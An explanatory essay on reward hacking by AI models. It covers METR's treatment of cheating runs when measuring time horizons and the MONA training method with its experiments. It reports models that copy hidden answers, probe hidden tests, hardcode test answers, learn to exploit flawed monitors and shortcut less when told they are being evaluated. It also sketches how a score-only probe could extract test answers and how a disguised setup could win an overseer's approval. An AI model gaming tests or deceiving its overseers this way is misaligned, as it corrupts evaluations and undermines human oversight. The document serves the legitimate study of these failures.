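Small differences in how evaluators classify runs can greatly change what they conclude about a model. METR measures ability by time horizon, a metric it proposed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model with a 50 per cent time horizon of two hours has an even chance of completing a task that takes a human expert two hours. The two hours measure the task's difficulty, not how long the model works on it.

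METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how a model's time horizon is calculated. METR gives the model six attempts at each of more than a hundred tasks and fits a curve that relates its chance of success to the time a human needs for the task. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. Language models, keyword searches and staff flag possible reward hacks, and several human reviewers then check the flagged runs.

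When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. METR counts a run as cheating if the model improves its result by exploiting a bug or using a strategy that the task disallows, instead of solving it "within the expected evaluation constraints". The word "expected" leaves room for what the designers meant but did not write down. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

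| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Remove them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. The middle estimate is also very uncertain, since the top of its interval is nearly 900 times the bottom.

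The estimates can move so far apart because they count cheating differently. Suppose a model attempts a 16-hour task six times. It succeeds twice and fails once without cheating, and cheats on the other three attempts. Its success rate is 2 out of 6 (33 per cent) if cheating counts as failure, 2 out of 3 (67 per cent) if the cheating runs are excluded, and 5 out of 6 (83 per cent) if cheating counts as success. The curve probably crosses 50 per cent before 16 hours in the first case and later in the other two. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks, and removing GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating attempts left no data for several informative long tasks.

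Removing the disputed runs can also bias the result. In most of the models and games tested in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, hacking became more common as the task became harder. If GPT-5.6 Sol mainly cheated when it could not find an honest solution, removing those runs excludes likely failures and makes the estimate too high. Counting them as failures makes the estimate too low if the model could have solved those tasks honestly.

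METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It used other benchmark results and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was probably not far ahead of its competitors. It also believes that its prompts and the exact task wording can affect how often a model cheats.

The choice between the three methods matters less when models cheat less. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. But a low rate may mean that evaluators detect less of the cheating, and METR warned that future models might learn to avoid detection. In one environment, peralice found that Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34 per cent of runs, but in 7 per cent when the prompt added that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour.

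### When does debugging become setup?

METR gives two examples of cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol. In one, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. This is easy to classify as cheating because copying the answer doesn't solve the task. In the other, the model put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

The second example is closer to ordinary debugging. A programmer who submits a draft also wants to learn something about the tests, such as which ones the program fails. Code that reports where the program crashed and code that copies out the tests both return information that raises the expected final score, but only the first is a normal way to find a bug. The difference is whether the information helps the model write a program that works in general or only one that passes these particular tests.

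A model could get the same information without any suspicious code. Suppose ten hidden tests each expect "yes" or "no", always run in the same order, and the model sees only how many it passed. It could first submit a program that always answers "no", then change one answer at a time. A higher score after changing the first answer means the first test expects "yes", and a lower score means it expects "no". Eleven submissions are enough to reveal all ten answers. Each submission looks like a bad draft, and only the sequence suggests that the model is collecting answers. A judge labeling the second submission on its own would have little basis for calling it exploit setup.

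The verdict on the whole run can be just as uncertain. A model might probe the tests, notice a case it had overlooked and write a correct general solution. Marking the run as a failure hides the model's ability to write that solution, while marking it as a success ignores that the model found the missing case by probing. An evaluator could repeat the task without intermediate submissions, but this would also remove the feedback that an honest programmer was supposed to have.

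## Can training prevent exploit setups without first defining intent?

If judges can't reliably recognise exploit setup before the exploit happens, a developer might prefer a training method that doesn't require them to. Farquhar and colleagues designed one, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), and built Camera Dropbox and the test-writing task to try it out. MONA trains each action on the reward for that action alone, plus an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes this forecast without seeing the outcome.

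### The MONA objective

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the reward for an action plus the total reward expected from all later steps. MONA replaces the expected later rewards with a single approval term, *A*, so in state *sᵢ* it favours the action *aᵢ* that maximises

*r*(*sᵢ*, *aᵢ*) + *A*(*sᵢ*, *aᵢ*).

Ordinary training and MONA both take the future into account. Ordinary training does this by optimising for future reward, so it can find any plan that earns a high reward. MONA relies on the overseer's foresight instead, so it reinforces a long plan only if the steps look useful to the overseer.

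An ordinary agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward in the episode. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has this incentive only over the immediate state, the immediate reward and the approval. In their proof, which uses a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, an agent has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows runs from its action, through that thing, to a quantity in its objective. Under ordinary training, these paths run through every later state to every later reward. A MONA agent's action still affects those states and rewards, but they are not part of the objective for that action.

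The test-writing task shows why nobody has to label a step as setup. The reward for the tests has a weight of 0.1 relative to the reward for the code. Suppose the model can write ten easy tests or ten thorough ones, all valid and correct, and that its code will pass every easy test but only 60 per cent of the thorough ones. Leaving out smaller penalties, the two methods credit the tests as follows:

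| Tests | Reward for the tests | Later reward for the code | Credit under ordinary training | Credit under MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten easy ones | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Ten thorough ones | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

Ordinary training gives the easy tests an advantage of 0.4, which makes them more common. MONA gives them neither an advantage nor a penalty.

Many other methods depend on detecting the hack. *Steering RL Training*, a benchmark of such methods, compares penalising the answers that a monitor flags with screening them out. Penalties reduced hacking more, but they also harmed coding performance more when the monitor was inaccurate. The model sometimes learned to exploit flaws in the monitor. MONA does not need a monitor for hacks, although its agent still has an incentive to influence the approval it receives.

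### Results with language models

In the test-writing experiment, Farquhar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, on 649 programming problems and kept 500 others for evaluation. A fixed copy of the same model scored the tests. Each test earned 1 point if its input was valid and its expected output correct, 0.3 if only one of these held, and 0 otherwise.

Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a "bad programmer" and write an incorrect solution, to leave room for improvement. They acknowledge that this instruction may have affected what it learned. They trained ten runs with each method for about 1,500 steps, using the same rewards. The methods differed only in whether the reward for the code also counted towards the tests.

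After about 500 steps of ordinary training, the model typically wrote one trivial test ten times, and it later settled on pairing the repeated test with code that always returned the same value. The ordinarily trained model earned more reward than the MONA model but did worse on held-out tests that the researchers had prepared. Farquhar and colleagues show both results as training curves and give no final scores.

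For the sorting problem, the MONA model called Python's built-in sorting function. The reward subtracted 0.002 for each character of code, and the hack of returning the list unchanged was eight characters shorter, which reduced the penalty by 0.016. Farquhar and colleagues think this penalty made the hack especially attractive, so a different reward might have led to less hacking.

For the problem about capital letters, the ordinary model tested only single words and an empty string. The MONA model also tested whole sentences and single letters, though some of its expected answers were wrong. Its reward did not favour this variety, so it probably came from habits the model already had. MONA would not necessarily have corrected a model that began with narrow tests. The reward for correctness may even favour narrow tests slightly, because simple tests are easier to get right.

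A second experiment used invented loan applications. The model first rewrote an application, with a penalty if a monitor found any reference to the applicant's nationality, and then accepted or rejected the loan using only the rewritten version. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the rewarded decision every time, while cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

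With ordinary training, the model exceeded this limit and almost never triggered the monitor. Its performance fell sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality in an application, which confirmed that its decisions depended on nationality. The MONA model scored close to 0.4, and the same change had no effect on it. The researchers ran each method five times.

### Planning horizon and noisy approval

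Both language-model tasks have only two steps, so Farquhar and colleagues used Camera Dropbox to study longer plans. They varied the planning horizon, the number of steps over which the agent maximises reward. A horizon of 1 is MONA, and a horizon of 50, the full episode, is ordinary reinforcement learning. To simulate an overseer, they calculated the best policy under the true reward. The approval for each step was the return that policy could still expect afterwards.

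Consider again the agent that has just pushed its box down beside the hole, with three steps left on the intended route and ten on the exploit. Suppose the two plans now require moves in opposite directions, so a step towards one goal adds a step to the other:

| Next move | Best return still available under the proxy | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the position for pushing the box in | 1.89 | 0.98 |
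| Towards the other box | 1.91 | 0.96 |

Ordinary training favours going to the other box, while MONA favours finishing with the first. Leaving the first box gets lower approval only because it delays the intended task, so the overseer doesn't have to recognise the move as part of an exploit.

With accurate approval, MONA learned the intended behaviour, and hacking became more common as the horizon grew. The researchers then added random noise to the approval, with standard deviations of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9 in their main results. The two approvals in the example differ by only 0.02, so with noise of 0.3 the better move would get the higher approval only about 52 per cent of the time. Agents with noisy approval needed a longer horizon to do the task well, probably because the longer horizon included the actual reward for a box. A longer horizon can also include the exploit's reward, but even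 with a lot of noise, there was a horizon that gave strong performance and no hacking.

In another test, Farquhar and colleagues removed the approval. The agent then needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but it avoided hacking better than an agent with very noisy approval. The short horizon prevents the exploit without any information about what the designers want, but making a short-sighted agent competent requires approval from someone who judges what is useful.

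In another experiment, a neural network started from a policy that always hacked, and MONA trained it to push in a single box. The agent already knew the exploit, so MONA worked by no longer reinforcing it, not merely by keeping the agent from discovering it.

In a variant where blocking the camera took up to three boxes, longer horizons remained safe when the exploit was more complex. To choose a horizon on this basis, a developer would need to know the length of the shortest exploit. Developers usually won't know this, so Farquhar and colleagues recommend a conservative estimate.

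### Where intent comes back in

The simulated overseer's forecasts in Camera Dropbox came from the true reward. The designers did not label the blocking push as setup, but they had already decided that the second box was unwanted.

The outcome therefore depends on what the overseer forecasts. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA produces an optimal policy for the written reward if the approval equals the best return still available under that reward. They present this as evidence that MONA can perform well. In Camera Dropbox, however, the optimal policy for the written reward is the exploit. The proxy column in the table above is this kind of approval, and fetching the second box scores higher on it. An overseer who predicted reward perfectly would train the exploit, so the approval has to reflect usefulness for the intended task.

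MONA moves the question of intent from the classification of steps to the overseer's judgement, which makes it easier to answer. The overseer can compare the actions available now without a general definition of intent or a list of exploits. An overseer who had never thought of blocking the camera would still see little point in walking away from a box that was ready to go in. The scoring of the tests ignored coverage, which suggests that even a very incomplete judgement can be enough.

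MONA would not settle disputed cases, though, because it would train whichever behaviour the overseer preferred. An overseer who thinks the airline sells flexibility would approve of upgrading a basic economy ticket before changing the flight, while one who thinks such bookings should never change would not. If the overseer has misunderstood the airline, the agent learns to act on that misunderstanding.

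The overseer may also approve a disguised setup, because a MONA agent gains from making its current action look useful, whether or not it is. Letting the agent explain its action could help the overseer understand it, but Farquhar and colleagues warn that this can make single-step hacking more likely.

A reader of the blog post by Farquhar and colleagues objected that training might teach an agent to impress its judges without getting anything done. Shah, one of the authors, replied that he saw little reason to expect this from an agent less capable than people. If an overseer carelessly approved a click on a restaurant's menu when the agent should be booking a table, the overseer could then see the mistake in the history and approve going back. Shah also suggested showing the overseer the immediate result of each action. This is a good answer for honest mistakes by a weak agent. But MONA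 is meant for agents that may be much more capable than their overseers, and an overseer would see no reason to go back if a mistake looked like progress.

### Six ways to construct approval

Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to construct approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe. Each leaves a different opening for exploit setup or rejects a different amount of good preparation:

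| Basis for approving a step | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Whether it would help the overseer finish the task in their own way | Rejects preparation the overseer couldn't make use of |
| How useful the overseer expects it to be if the agent continues | Accepts setup that looks useful |
| A forecast by a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a high reward without mentioning that it comes from an exploit |
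| The result when the overseer completes the task in a simulator | The overseer may complete an exploit without realising it |
| The result when the agent completes the task in a simulator | Accepts any exploit that works in the simulator |
| The actual result | The same as ordinary reinforcement learning |

The first method is similar to defining intent as the plan the designers pictured, and it has the same fault of excluding good ideas that nobody thought of. The second allows strategies that the overseer could not have devised but can understand, since judging a plan is often easier than producing one. Farquhar and colleagues expect the second method to be the right choice in many cases and used it in their main experiments.

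In the last three methods, a measured result replaces the overseer's opinion, and a flawed measure can again reward an exploit. Reward hacking returned in the loan task when the researchers computed approval from simulated outcomes. The danger is less obvious with the prediction market because it still produces a forecast. If traders notice that nationality influences the loan decisions, they may correctly predict a high reward, and the overseer may approve without learning why.

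### The case for hindsight

*RLHS* (2025) argues the opposite, that judging actions before their consequences are known can itself misalign a model, because people rate an interaction by the results they expect and the model can influence those expectations. Suppose a shopping assistant wrongly tells a customer that a camera is waterproof. The customer may rate the conversation highly at the time but would rate it much lower after dropping the camera in a pool. RLHS therefore shows evaluators simulated consequences before they give feedback, and the paper gives a theoretical argument that this generally reduces misalignment.

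The two methods address different failures. The false claim about the camera is a single-step hack that hindsight would expose but MONA would not prevent. But outcome-based feedback also gives the agent a reason to arrange those outcomes over several steps. Farquhar and colleagues consider it safer to keep feedback based on foresight and handle single-step hacks separately, for example by giving overseers better tools for checking actions. Their result with simulated outcomes supports this for one task, but it doesn't show which kind of error is more common in ordinary use.

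*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that carry out long tasks, describes nearly all the work it reviews on feedback for individual steps as trying to improve that feedback without paying people to label the steps. It also covers research on giving credit to early steps, such as saving a note that becomes useful only when the agent reads it later. Better credit for early steps helps an agent learn to prepare, but if the credit depends on the final reward, it should also help the agent learn to set up exploits. MONA rules out step-level rewards derived from outcomes for this reason.

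### Can a model learn to be the overseer?

People could not judge every action in a large training run, so a practical version of MONA would probably need a model to supply much of the approval. Heath tested this in Camera Dropbox. He repeated the original value-iteration experiment with the released code and compared his neural network runs with the figures Farquhar and colleagues released. Those figures show no hacking and 99.9 per cent intended behaviour for MONA with approval based on the true reward.

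Heath's learned overseer consisted of two simple classifiers. One predicted the probability that a step would lead to the intended behaviour, the other the probability that it would lead to a hack, and the approval was the difference between them. Training the classifiers required examples of each kind of behaviour, so Heath first had to distinguish intended behaviour from hacking. This version of MONA therefore still requires a definition of intent, though it is applied to how an episode turns out and not to each early step.

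The agent trained with the best learned overseer also showed no hacking, but it did what the designers intended in only 11.9 per cent of cases. In almost all the others, it must have failed to get any box into the hole. An agent that usually fails has little opportunity to hack, so the lack of hacking is weak evidence that the overseer was safe. Heath trained this agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and mostly ran each version once. Longer training might produce a competent agent or bring the exploit back. He concludes that learned approval reintroduces the problem of oversight in another form, because the classifiers are themselves proxies that an agent could exploit.

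### Single-step hacks and lost discoveries

MONA does not prevent reward hacks that fit within a single step. In some of the test-writing runs, Farquhar and colleagues found code with a stored answer for each test. The final reward's penalty for long code removed the incentive to do this, but MONA itself did not prevent it. A designer can reduce the risk by choosing steps small enough for an overseer to evaluate. Dividing the task into steps no longer helps if a single step is large enough to contain both the setup and the exploit.

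MONA also does not guarantee that an agent will avoid multi-step hacks. If a step that sets up an exploit also looks good for some other reason, the agent learns it anyway and may benefit from it later. An agent might also pursue a plan because of goals it acquired elsewhere. Farquhar and colleagues claim only that MONA removes the incentive that reinforcement learning would otherwise provide, and they think an agent is unlikely to find a dangerous long exploit by accident.

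MONA also removes the incentive for good strategies the overseer doesn't understand. An expert would probably have given AlphaGo's Move 37 a low approval, and Farquhar and colleagues say a MONA agent would find such a move only with difficulty, if at all. The agent can still do more than copy people. They prove that if the approval accurately measures how well an expert would do after each action, a MONA agent earns at least as much reward as the expert, because it can choose the best action at every step. But the agent gets no credit for a preparation that helps only through later moves the expert would never make.

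In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time because they thought developers could still detect and correct reward hacking. Shah wrote that little of it was serious. METR's later findings on o3 and GPT-5.6 Sol weaken that view, although some of the hacks METR found could fit within a single step. For hacks that span several steps, the decision to use MONA depends on whether a developer would rather lose an unexplained strategy that works or reinforce one that only appears to work.
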